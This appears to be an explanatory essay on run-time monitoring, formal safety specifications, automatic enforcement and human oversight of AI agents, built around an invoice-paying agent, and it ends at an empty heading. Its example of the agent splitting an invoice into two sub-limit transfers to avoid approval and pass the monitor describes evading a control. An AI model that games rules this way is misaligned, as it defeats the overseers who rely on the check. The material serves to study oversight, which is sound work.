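# Run-time monitoring and human intervention in AI systems with formal safety specifications

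## What the specification, the monitor and the operator each do

Run-time monitoring checks a system's behaviour while the system is running, ideally early enough for someone to act before a fault does harm. Testing samples a system's behaviour before release, and formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every behaviour that a model of the system allows. A monitor covers only the current run, but it observes the real system rather than a model. Engineers have long monitored safety-critical machinery and business processes, and *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) adapted the method to large language models, which generate text and which companies now also use as agents to carry out tasks.

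Run-time monitoring needs a formal specification, which is a requirement written in a language with exact syntax and meaning, so that a program can decide whether a given run meets it. "Pay suppliers responsibly" is too vague to qualify, but "No transfer above $10,000 until a person has authorised it" is nearly precise enough and only needs to be expressed in logic.

### From a running agent to an intervention

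Take a company whose AI agent pays invoices. The agent reads what suppliers send, compares it with the orders on file, writes to staff when something is unclear, and sends payment instructions to the bank. The company has set one firm rule, the one about transfers above $10,000. (Alamdari and colleagues give nearly the same rule as an example from finance.)

At each step the agent receives an input, which may be empty, and produces an output. The trace is the recorded sequence of the system's states, inputs and outputs during a run. In the setting Alamdari and colleagues study, the trace holds only inputs and outputs, because a company that buys a language model from a supplier usually has no access to its code or internal parameters.

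A raw trace consists of emails, documents and bank instructions, but the rule depends on only two facts: that the agent sends a large transfer, and that a person has authorised it. A labelling function turns raw observations into the true-or-false facts used in the specification. The transfer is easy to label because the bank instruction contains the amount, which a program can compare with 10,000. Authorisation is harder. If the finance officer writes "fine by me if Dana is happy", the labelling function has to determine whether that counts as authorisation, and it may need Dana's reply from two days later to do so. Alamdari and colleagues therefore define the labelling function over the whole history so far, not just the latest message. A classifier, a unit test, another language model or a person's feedback can serve as the labelling function.

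The monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows. It reports "violated" if no possible continuation of the run could meet the specification, "satisfied" if no possible continuation could break it, and "undecided" otherwise. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never gives a wrong "violated" or "satisfied", provided the labelling function makes no mistakes. That condition is hard to meet when a language model does the labelling.

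A verdict alone does not change what the system does. An intervention is any action, by a person or a program, that changes the course of a run. Runtime enforcement is automatic intervention, in which a program blocks, changes or delays the system's outputs to keep the trace within the specification. An operator is a person who watches a running system and has the authority and means to change what it does, so a clerk who receives the alerts but cannot stop a payment is not an operator.

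What an intervention can achieve depends on where the monitor is placed. A monitor that reads the bank's log reports a forbidden transfer after the money has left, but if the monitor receives each proposed output before the bank does, a program or an operator can hold the transfer back. The formula and the verdict may be the same in both cases.

### The rule in linear temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with a way to express order in time. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed using it to reason about software. Earlier work on correctness had dealt mostly with programs that start, compute a result and stop. Pnueli also wanted to cover programs such as operating systems, which run indefinitely and are correct if they respond properly to each request. An invoice agent is this kind of program. His analysis relied mainly on two notions: invariance, meaning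 that a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, meaning that whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for monitoring, builds formulas from facts that are true or false at each step. The usual connectives join them: not (¬), and (∧), or (∨), implies (→). Three operators do most of the work of referring to time:

- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
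- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

"Until" is the basic temporal operator. "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means "not eventually not p".

Suppose an invoice for $14,200 arrives. Let *pay* be true at the step where the agent sends the money and *auth* at the step where a person authorises it. The obvious translation of the rule is ¬*pay* U *auth*, and it is slightly wrong. "Until" demands that its second part really does come about, so a run in which the officer turns the invoice down and the agent never pays would break the formula, although the company would be perfectly content with it. The intended rule is

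(¬*pay* U *auth*) ∨ □¬*pay*

In words: either authorisation comes and no payment precedes it, or the agent never pays. Logicians call this combination "weak until".

The formula covers one invoice. If *auth* stood for the approval of any invoice, the first approval would permanently satisfy the formula and every later transfer would pass. So the monitor needs a separate copy of the formula for each large invoice, with its own pair of facts. The table shows one copy in two possible runs.

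| Run | Step | Input and output | Facts true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Invoice arrives; agent files it | none | undecided |
| A | 2 | No input; agent asks the officer for approval | none | undecided |
| A | 3 | Officer approves; agent sends the transfer | *auth*, *pay* | satisfied |
| B | 1 | Invoice arrives; agent files it | none | undecided |
| B | 2 | No input; agent sends the transfer | *pay* | violated |
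| B | 3 | Officer approves; agent files the approval | *auth* | violated |

Run A passes because "until" restricts only the steps before *auth* becomes true, and within step 3 the approval, an input, comes before the transfer, an output. In run B, the approval comes too late to undo the violation.

### Safety and liveness

The transfer rule belongs to a class of requirements that suits monitors unusually well. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. A safety property forbids some bad thing from ever happening. Their formal condition is that any execution σ outside the property P has a finite opening stretch that is already beyond repair:

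if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β,

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. For the invoice agent the bad thing is a large transfer with no earlier approval, and the violation shows at the step where it occurs.

A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Here the condition runs the other way, since no finite beginning is ever hopeless:

for every finite sequence α there is a continuation β with αβ ∈ P.

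"If a valid invoice arrives, the agent must eventually pay it" is a liveness property, □(*invoice* → ◇*paid*). An agent complies whether it pays the same afternoon or eight months later. The monitor's verdict for this formula is always "undecided". A company that wants an alarm has to set a deadline. "Pay every valid invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, because a violation can be identified as soon as the thirtieth day ends without payment.

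Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is one of their examples. The first translation of the transfer rule was faulty because, besides the prohibition, it included the liveness requirement that somebody eventually give approval. From a finite trace, any monitor can report only violations of the safety part.

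An agent can satisfy a prohibition by doing nothing, which is a weakness of such rules. For example, an agent that never pays anyone never breaks the transfer rule. The programming newsletter Computer Things says that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, but this is slightly too broad, since an idle agent would miss the 30-day deadline.

### Approving each action, or watching and stepping in

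The finance officer can either approve large payments or supervise the agent. Under the transfer rule, the agent prepares each large payment and sends it only after the officer approves it. Engineers often call this having a human "in the loop". In the other arrangement, often called having a human "on the loop", the agent pays on its own while the officer watches payments and alerts on a screen and may stop a transfer or suspend the agent.

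When a payment needs the officer's approval, the money stays put until the officer acts, and a delay costs the company a late fee. When the officer only watches, the payment goes out unless the officer stops it, so a delay may cost the company the whole sum. Requiring approval for everything is therefore the safer default, but somebody has to read each request, which makes the agent as slow as that person.

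Of the two jobs, only approval appears in the specification's formula, as the fact *auth*, so a monitor can check that approval took place but not that the officer read the invoice before clicking. The watcher is not limited to what the formula covers and can catch problems that never reach the approver. Suppose the agent splits the $14,200 invoice into two transfers of $7,100. Neither exceeds the limit, so the agent asks for no approval and the monitor reports no violation. Only a person looking at the payments themselves, or a better rule, would catch the split.

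Companies can combine the arrangements, with approval above a threshold and supervision below it. The transfer rule fits such a scheme well.

### Why a proof before deployment leaves work for run time

An exact specification also opens the way to something more ambitious than monitoring, which is to prove in advance that the system will always comply. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of safety-critical AI should have to supply quantitative guarantees of this kind. Their scheme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure. (They use "safety" loosely, for the most important requirements of correct behaviour, whether or not these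 are safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense.)

The world model is needed because people care about outcomes. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a verifier can deal only with relations between a system's inputs and its outputs. One such relation is "the agent sends no large transfer instruction before an approval message". Proving an outcome such as "no money goes to a fraudster" would require a description of banks, suppliers and fraudsters.

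Such a proof applies only to the world as described. For example, the company might prove its agent compliant using a world model in which every invoice is in dollars and only the finance officer can open the approval page. If a British supplier then bills 9,500 pounds, which is more than $10,000, or a thief gets the officer's password, the proof still contains no error, but the world model no longer matches the company's actual situation.

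Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for the risk that the world model is wrong. If a specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved to comply relative to the model will comply in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and about 37 per cent over 1,000, though the actual probability may be much higher. But someone has to estimate ε, since its value can't be derived from a theorem.

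The proposed remedies mostly apply at run time. Relevant parts of the world model should be open to monitoring during operation, and if observations suggest that the model is inaccurate, the deployment infrastructure could disable the system. Switching off is not always safe, as with the controller of a moving car, so the proposals also include a trustworthy backup that can take over. Another suggestion is to deploy a system only for a limited period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again, which keeps n small.

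Even a company with a proof must therefore monitor both whether the trace meets the specification and whether the assumptions behind the proof still hold. For the invoice agent, the second check could be as simple as an alert on any currency other than dollars. Most companies will have no proof, because formal verification is often hard even for relatively simple programs, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, and language models are more complex. Those companies depend entirely on the monitor and on whoever responds to it.

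### Three views and five questions

There are three views on who should intervene during operation. Some think machines should enforce the specification, because a program can check every step and respond at once. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this view, since they want a rapid automatic response when the world model fails. Others think people must use their judgment during operation, because situations will arise that nobody foresaw when writing the specification. A third group thinks no one should rely on operators, because their attention lapses and a warning may leave them too little time to think.

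The disagreement comes down to five questions.

- What can a monitor observe? The amount of a transfer is plain to read, but whether an ambiguous email amounts to authorisation is a matter of interpretation.
- How early does a warning come? An alert that appears with the bank's confirmation leaves the officer nothing to prevent.
- Which interventions work? Holding back a payment is reliable in a way that asking for the money back is not.
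- Which events should reach a person? An officer who must look at every invoice will soon look at none of them properly.
- What happens when the specification is wrong? The rule lets a split invoice through, and it will also hold up an urgent $12,000 repair bill while the only person who can approve it is on a plane.

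## The case for automatic enforcement

Supporters of automatic enforcement want people to write, audit and amend the specification, and a program to apply it while the system runs. They argue that a program responds quickly and monitors the system constantly, and that using one makes safety easier to prove. Modern controllers are often too complex to verify, and a controller that is still learning is even harder to verify because nobody knows its behaviour in advance, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. If a small enforcement program filters the controller's commands before they take effect, engineers can concentrate their proofs on that program. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) add in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that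 engineers need not repeat it when they replace the controller.

For the invoice agent, a program only needs to block the forbidden transfer. Moving machines are harder because a command can make a violation inevitable well before it happens. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. The program has to act while the state is still *recoverable*, meaning that at least one course of action avoids every violation. Determining which states are recoverable requires a world model, and engineers have developed several mechanisms for doing it.

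### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the main controller with a backup controller, which is simpler and which engineers trust. The main controller may be a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a human pilot. At each check the enforcement program goes through three steps:

1. It takes the command that the main controller proposes and uses the world model to predict the next state.
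2. It determines whether the backup controller, starting from that predicted state, could still bring the system to a safe state (one in which it can remain without violating the specification) with no violation on the way.
3. If so, it passes the command on unchanged. If not, it discards the command and the backup controller takes over.

The guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state, and any command that passes the check leads to another one. When a command fails the check, the backup controller acts from the current state, which the previous check showed to be recoverable.

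Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². The specification is that it never hits the wall. The backup controller simply brakes as hard as it can, and the safe state is standing still. The stopping distance is

v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m.

A program that checked continuously could wait until the wall was 40 m away before switching. With a check every 0.5 seconds, the vehicle covers another 10 m between checks even without accelerating, so the threshold for switching has to be 50 m.

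Suppose the vehicle is 63, 53 and 43 m from the wall at successive checks. At 53 m it can continue because it will still have room to stop at the next check. At 43 m the program brakes at once, because the next check would come at 33 m, too late to stop in time. The vehicle stops 3 m short of the wall. With a threshold of 40 m, the program would have waited until 33 m to brake, and the vehicle would have hit the wall at about 8 m/s. The threshold must be higher if the main controller can accelerate between checks. At 2 m/s², the vehicle would reach 21 m/s by the next check, so the program would have to switch to braking at about 54 m.

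For this vehicle, a one-line formula is enough for step 2. More complicated machines rarely have such a formula, so their enforcement programs simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check. Simulation copes well with changing surroundings, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it also allows even the backup controller to be unverified. The program checks each escape route that the controller proposes, and if a new one fails, it follows the last one that passed.

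Designers also have to decide when the main controller regains control. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may drive straight at the wall again, making the vehicle alternate between full braking and normal driving. Designers can instead keep the backup controller in charge until a further condition is met, such as an operator reviewing the problem and approving the switch back.

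### Computing which actions to block

The problem is especially acute in reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and some of the trials are dangerous. A shield is a program that removes dangerous actions from the agent's choices, both during and after training. Könighofer and colleagues describe how to compute a shield from a model of the agent's environment and a safety property written in temporal logic.

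The computation treats operation as a game between the agent and the environment. At each step the agent picks an action and the environment picks any response that the model allows. The environment wins if a violation ever occurs. The algorithm begins with every state that does not itself violate the specification. It then removes each state in which, for every action the agent could take, the environment has a response that leads outside the set. Other states may then fail the same test, so the algorithm repeats the pass until it removes nothing. The remaining set, a fixed point of the procedure, is the largest set of states in which the agent can stay forever, however the environment behaves.

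For example, a warehouse cart moves towards a wall in whole squares, at a speed of 0 to 3 squares per step. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same, and it then moves at the new speed. The floor is icy, so whenever the cart moves, the environment may push it one square further.

- On the first pass, the algorithm strikes out speed 2 with fewer than 2 free squares ahead, and speed 3 with fewer than 3, since the cart may slide that far even while braking.
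- On the second pass, it strikes out speed 3 with 3 or 4 free squares. Braking from there can leave the cart at speed 2 with 0 or 1 free squares, and those states have already gone.
- The third pass removes nothing.

The shield then permits exactly the actions that keep the cart inside the remaining set. At speed 2 with 5 free squares, the cart may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate, because accelerating could leave it at speed 3 with one free square. The shield is as permissive as it can be, because it forbids an action only if the environment could make that action lead to a crash. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action and replaces the choice if it is forbidden.

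Könighofer and colleagues describe a large trial in which Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari video games and used shields to produce the safest learning agents for those games at the time. However, the shields looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so they did not guarantee safety indefinitely, as solving the full safety game would. Video games are also an easier test, because the game program is itself an exact world model.

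Outside such settings, the method soon becomes hard to scale. A shield computed in advance has to cover every action in every reachable state, which is impractical for a large environment and impossible for one that is partly unknown. Könighofer's group has also tried analysing only the next few steps while the agent is running. That analysis has no guaranteed finishing time, so it suits only agents that can stop and wait. Where some risk is unavoidable, a probabilistic shield blocks actions that would leave the probability of staying safe below a threshold. For machines whose position and speed vary continuously, no algorithm can compute the most permissive enforcer in every case, so engineers use one that forbids more than necessary.

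### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex system does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully, which wears out machinery and may be unpleasant for passengers. An enforcement program that uses a control barrier function adjusts the command gradually instead.

Let x be the state of the system and u the command, and suppose the state changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what the system does by itself and g describes how the command acts on it. The engineer looks for a function h that is zero or positive on a set of recoverable states and negative outside it. At every moment the program takes the proposed command u_des and replaces it with the u that solves

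minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The term ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set, h is large, and the inequality lets it fall quickly. Near the boundary, h may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all, so the state cannot cross the boundary. If the proposed command already satisfies the inequality, the program does not change it.

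For the vehicle, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and u the acceleration. A suitable function is h = 10d − v², which is positive whenever the stopping distance v²/10 is shorter than d. Because d falls at rate v and v changes at rate u, h changes at rate −10v − 2vu. With α(h) = h/2, the inequality works out as

u ≤ −5 + (10d − v²)/(4v).

At 20 m/s it gives these limits:

| Distance to the wall | Highest permitted acceleration |
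|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 60 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

In practice, a vehicle under this control would never reach the last two rows at 20 m/s, because it would have begun to slow down at 80 m. The smooth ride therefore requires an earlier intervention. A steeper α allows a later intervention but makes the braking more abrupt. With α(h) = 2h, the vehicle may hold 20 m/s until the wall is 50 m away.

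Most of the difficulty lies in finding h. The distance d does not work as h because its rate of change, −v, does not include the acceleration, so the program has nothing to adjust. The inequality must also have a solution within the machine's physical limits at every point of the set. Full braking always satisfies it here, but for a complicated machine, Hobbs and colleagues describe finding a large set with this property as the key challenge. Some researchers restrict h to simple forms that are easy to compute, and Könighofer and colleagues note that the resulting controllers are overly cautious.

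### The ground-collision system on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), an enforcement system, has flown on F-16 fighter aircraft since late 2014. It is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the main controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It ends the manoeuvre once the aircraft will clear the terrain. The developers chose a single fixed manoeuvre over one optimised for each situation. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots know this one from training.

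Hobbs and colleagues list the collision-avoidance system's requirements in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. They report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. To do no harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or after a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt any manoeuvre. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can reduce the safety margins for low flying or switch the system off.

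Developers had to express "do not interfere" as a number before they could build a system to meet it. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a hard recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the developers derived a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground. An automatic recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds left does not interfere, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

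The developers had good reason to be so careful. In a psychological study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Enforcement that people can disable protects them only if they tolerate it enough to leave it on. Auto GCAS keeps pilots' tolerance by waiting almost until the last moment to intervene.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Altitude warnings sounded in the cockpit, but he was unconscious and could not respond. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, had seen the danger by the time the student passed 12,500 feet, and radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000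 feet above the ground.

The instructor's judgement was good, but he had no means of acting on it. Automatic enforcement is most clearly worth having in such situations. However, one save is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and the task suits the method unusually well because "Do not hit the ground" is an easy specification to write, mountains are mapped and do not move, and engineers know how an F-16 flies.

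### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees depend on a world model. Suppose the road in front of the wall is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s². The program switches at 50 m, as designed, and the vehicle hits the wall at 10 m/s. Engineers can protect against this by basing the model on the worst braking they expect. At 3 m/s², the threshold rises to about 77 m, and the vehicle brakes earlier than necessary whenever the road is dry.

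The guarantees also assume that the sensors report the true state and that the program finishes each check on time. Simplex depends on the backup controller performing as predicted. A shield depends on the game including every move the real environment can make, so the one computed above would fail if a patch of ice pushed the cart two squares. The barrier inequality applies to continuous motion, but a computer updates the command only at intervals, so a careful design adds a margin. None of these mechanisms helps if the specification is wrong.

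The bound that Dalrymple and colleagues give for model error, (1 − ε)ⁿ, falls to about 0.37 after 1,000 steps when ε is 0.001. A vehicle that checks twice a second reaches 1,000 steps in just over eight minutes. To keep the bound at 0.99 over those steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000.

These figures come from multiplying the factors, which is valid if ε limits the risk at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step. If ε limits only the overall risk at each step, the errors might never coincide, so the only bound that holds in general is 1 − nε, which is zero in the example.

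Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation certification rules call a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. With two checks a second, the formula requires ε to be around one in seven trillion to meet that standard. The formula is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a violation, but no realistic amount of testing could establish so small an ε. Engineers have to argue for it from physics, generous margins and run-time checks that the model still fits.

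### From aircraft to general-purpose AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this style of engineering to AI systems in general, including ones much more capable than today's. They do not think testing is enough to ensure safety, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release and users still bypassed its safety precautions within a day.

The scheme of world model, specification and verifier allows different degrees of rigour. The lowest level of its scale for world models has no explicit model. Higher levels use simulators that nobody can inspect, then causal models that human experts have fully audited, and, near the top, models proven to follow from the laws of physics. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

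All this is far too much to write by hand, so AI would draft the models and search for proofs. A checking program of a few hundred lines would verify each proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found it. People would exercise their judgement earlier, before deployment, when experts would audit the model and the specification, and regulators and the public could dispute the assumptions and the level of risk.

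The weak point is the world model. A fighter aircraft needs a terrain map and a description of how it flies, but an assistant that answers questions for millions of people needs far more. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require predicting what people will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable may not be achievable. They suggest specifying a range of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them. This works if the range is narrow, but if it is wide, hardly any advice can be proved harmless.

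Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the general objection that the world may be too complex to model adequately, even in principle. They answer first that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but may also leave it too weak to be useful.

They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to escape human control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is less convincing, because knowledge inside a neural network is not a model that people can read and audit, and a system can do great harm that it never predicted.

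The best reply from advocates of automatic enforcement is that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An operator who decides that a payment looks normal also relies on a model, but one that nobody can inspect. This argument supports making assumptions explicit, but it does not show that anyone can make them accurate enough to remove the need for human judgement while a general-purpose system is operating.

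### ARIA's programme and its change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, set out to test the idea in practice. Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, described the plan in *Safeguarded AI*. It centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent operate only within agreed specifications. The most advanced general models would help experts write the world model and the specification. These models would also search for proofs and train a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify. If verification of that controller failed during operation, a backup with stronger guarantees but lower performance would take over, much as in Simplex.

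Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in at least one real setting, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. He also hoped that rival AI developers might find it in their interest to agree to use powerful AI only in this form, if gatekeepers could make it safe to use within 15 years and deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. By April 2025 nine research teams had funding for the applications part of the programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

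ARIA dropped the plan because AI was progressing so quickly. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped the machine-learning part just before applications closed because he now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. ARIA then also cancelled the next round of physical applications, which was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying powerful AI than open access through a chat interface. Safer deployment does less good when anyone can get high-risk AI elsewhere, and the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, states that events had falsified the hypothesis that such AI might not become openly available.

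Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised thesis in May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She attributes the change to the pace of progress and to the reduced likelihood of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. ARIA has moved the £18 million intended for training models into open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and hardware. A further £22 million pays for eight cybersecurity projects.

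Neither reason shows that gatekeepers fail, but ARIA has also given up the large trial that might have shown whether they work, so the doubt about world models remains. A world model is easier to build for software, because it has to cover the program's inputs, the hardware and what an attacker can do, but can usually leave out the economy and human psychology. Ammann also cites a precedent, the American defence programme HACMS, whose formally verified components withstood sustained attack by test teams, in one case on board a helicopter with a crew. Such proofs have always taken much more work as systems grow, and she is betting that AI can change that.

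People and machines still divide the work in the same way after the change of plan. Ammann writes that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully. She still lists a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller among the later applications. The hope is still that AI will one day work safely in fields that now require a person to oversee every step.

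## The case for human judgement during operation

Supporters of human judgement doubt that writing and auditing a specification before deployment is enough, however carefully people do it. They want a person to watch the running system and have the power to overrule it, partly because no specification covers every case. Suppose a supplier emails the invoice agent to say that its bank details have changed, and attaches a bill for $9,000. The amount is under the limit, so the agent pays and the monitor raises no alert. An experienced finance officer would phone the supplier before paying, because a sudden change of bank details is a common sign of fraud.

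The company could add a rule about changed bank details, but companies often think of such rules only after losing money. Other decisions are hard to reduce to a rule. A small supplier may ask for payment three weeks early because it can't otherwise pay its staff, which raises a moral question, or demand full payment for goods that arrived damaged, which raises a legal one.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the hope that people are better than AI systems at weighing ethical considerations and social norms, and at judging unusual cases. They also report critics' objection that organisations often adopt an AI system because they expect it to decide better than their experts, and then ask the same experts to check it. This objection is strong for routine work such as comparing an invoice with an order, but much weaker for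 unusual cases such as the supplier that can't pay its staff.

Supporters also argue that someone must be accountable for a decision, meaning that they have to explain and justify it. A program can't do this for a supplier that went bankrupt while waiting to be paid. On its own, this argument requires an operator only when the decision depended on facts that emerged during the run, which nobody could have considered earlier. Otherwise, the company's directors or the people who wrote the specification could answer for the decision.

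### Layers and aims of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Someone must assign this job and train the person who does it, so a colleague who happens to notice a strange payment is not overseeing the agent. The definition also suggests how to divide the work between the officer and a monitor. Established criteria, such as the $10,000 limit, and some legal provisions can go into a formal specification, while professional judgement mostly stays with the officer.

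The framework puts the agent, its users and the company's procedures in a "task layer", and surrounds it with an "oversight layer" that often needs at least three parts:

- *Real-time* oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. The finance officer holds a doubtful transfer.
- *Systemic* oversight looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system or the way people use it. A developer finds that the agent misreads one supplier's invoices and corrects the fault.
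- *Compliance* oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer finds that the company keeps paying late and orders a change.

The split invoice shows why one layer may not be enough. An officer who sees the two smaller transfers on different days may find nothing odd about either, but a monthly review could reveal that both belong to the same order. People in every layer repeat the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening and observing the effect, and they can pass on a problem they lack the means to solve.

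Gaube and colleagues describe three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the agent crashes halfway through a batch, the officer can pay the rest by hand, provided the officer can tell which suppliers have already been paid. *Error detection* is harder because the agent is still working and gives no sign of trouble. The officer has to spot the wrong payment among the correct ones and decide whether to override it.

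The most demanding aim is *synergy*, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices and gets 20 wrong. The officer reviews them all and corrects 15 of the mistakes, but also overrules 30 decisions that were right. That leaves 5 + 30 = 35 mistakes, compared with 20 for the agent alone. If the officer corrects c mistakes and introduces w new ones, the pair makes fewer mistakes than the agent only when w < c. For synergy, the pair must also make fewer than the officer would alone. Counting all mistakes equally can be misleading, though, because paying a fraudster usually costs far more than delaying an honest supplier's payment.

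There is little evidence that people achieve synergy. Sterz and colleagues find mixed results in the research. Operators have caught real errors by automated systems, but critics see no proof that anyone can yet combine human and machine abilities reliably. One promising method narrows the person's choice. The system produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks, restricting people to the set made the joint decisions more accurate. The method could help an officer choose which of twelve budgets to charge, but it would help little in deciding whether an invoice is genuine, because a set containing both "yes" and "no" rules nothing out.

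### Four conditions for an effective operator

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The finance officer needs a control that holds a transfer before the bank executes it, and permission to use it without first finding a manager. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence. The hold button is a pseudo-option if it sends a request that the IT desk will read the next morning, while the bank executes payments every hour. Suspending every payment on the last day of the month is a real option, though an unattractive one.

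*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy. The officer needs more than a red light beside a payment to do this. They need to see the invoice next to the order, the supplier's old and new bank details, other recent payments to the same supplier, and the email that the labelling function classified as authorisation. They also need to know how much time is left before the money is sent, and whether the button holds one payment or all of them.

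Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways this knowledge can be missing. The new bank details may be in a program that the officer can't open, so the information is unavailable. They may be on the screen in small grey type among forty other fields, and the officer fails to detect them. Or the officer may read them and misinterpret the change as routine, since honest suppliers change banks too.

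*Self-control* means being able to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Someone who is severely sleep-deprived lacks it, and so may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues count even a worker who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague as self-controlled, because the worker still acts on a decision. A finance officer who clicks "approve" for the two-hundredth time that day while thinking about something else is less clearly self-controlled. The officer therefore needs breaks and some variety in the work, although experiments on attention cast doubt on how much these help.

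*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. An accomplice of the fraudster could meet the other three conditions but not this one. More often, the problem is a conflict of roles. For example, the officer who should stop doubtful payments may also earn a bonus for paying suppliers quickly. Similarly, if holding a payment requires a written report and approving it requires nothing, some officers will approve payments they doubt. Designers can't prevent bad intentions, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good ones more likely.

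Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" power and knowledge undefined, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different amounts of each. A company can therefore use the conditions to find out what its officer lacks, but not to prove that the officer has enough. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. By their definition, an officer might meet all four conditions and still be ineffective. To find out, the company would need figures on losses with and without the officer.

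### What Article 14 requires

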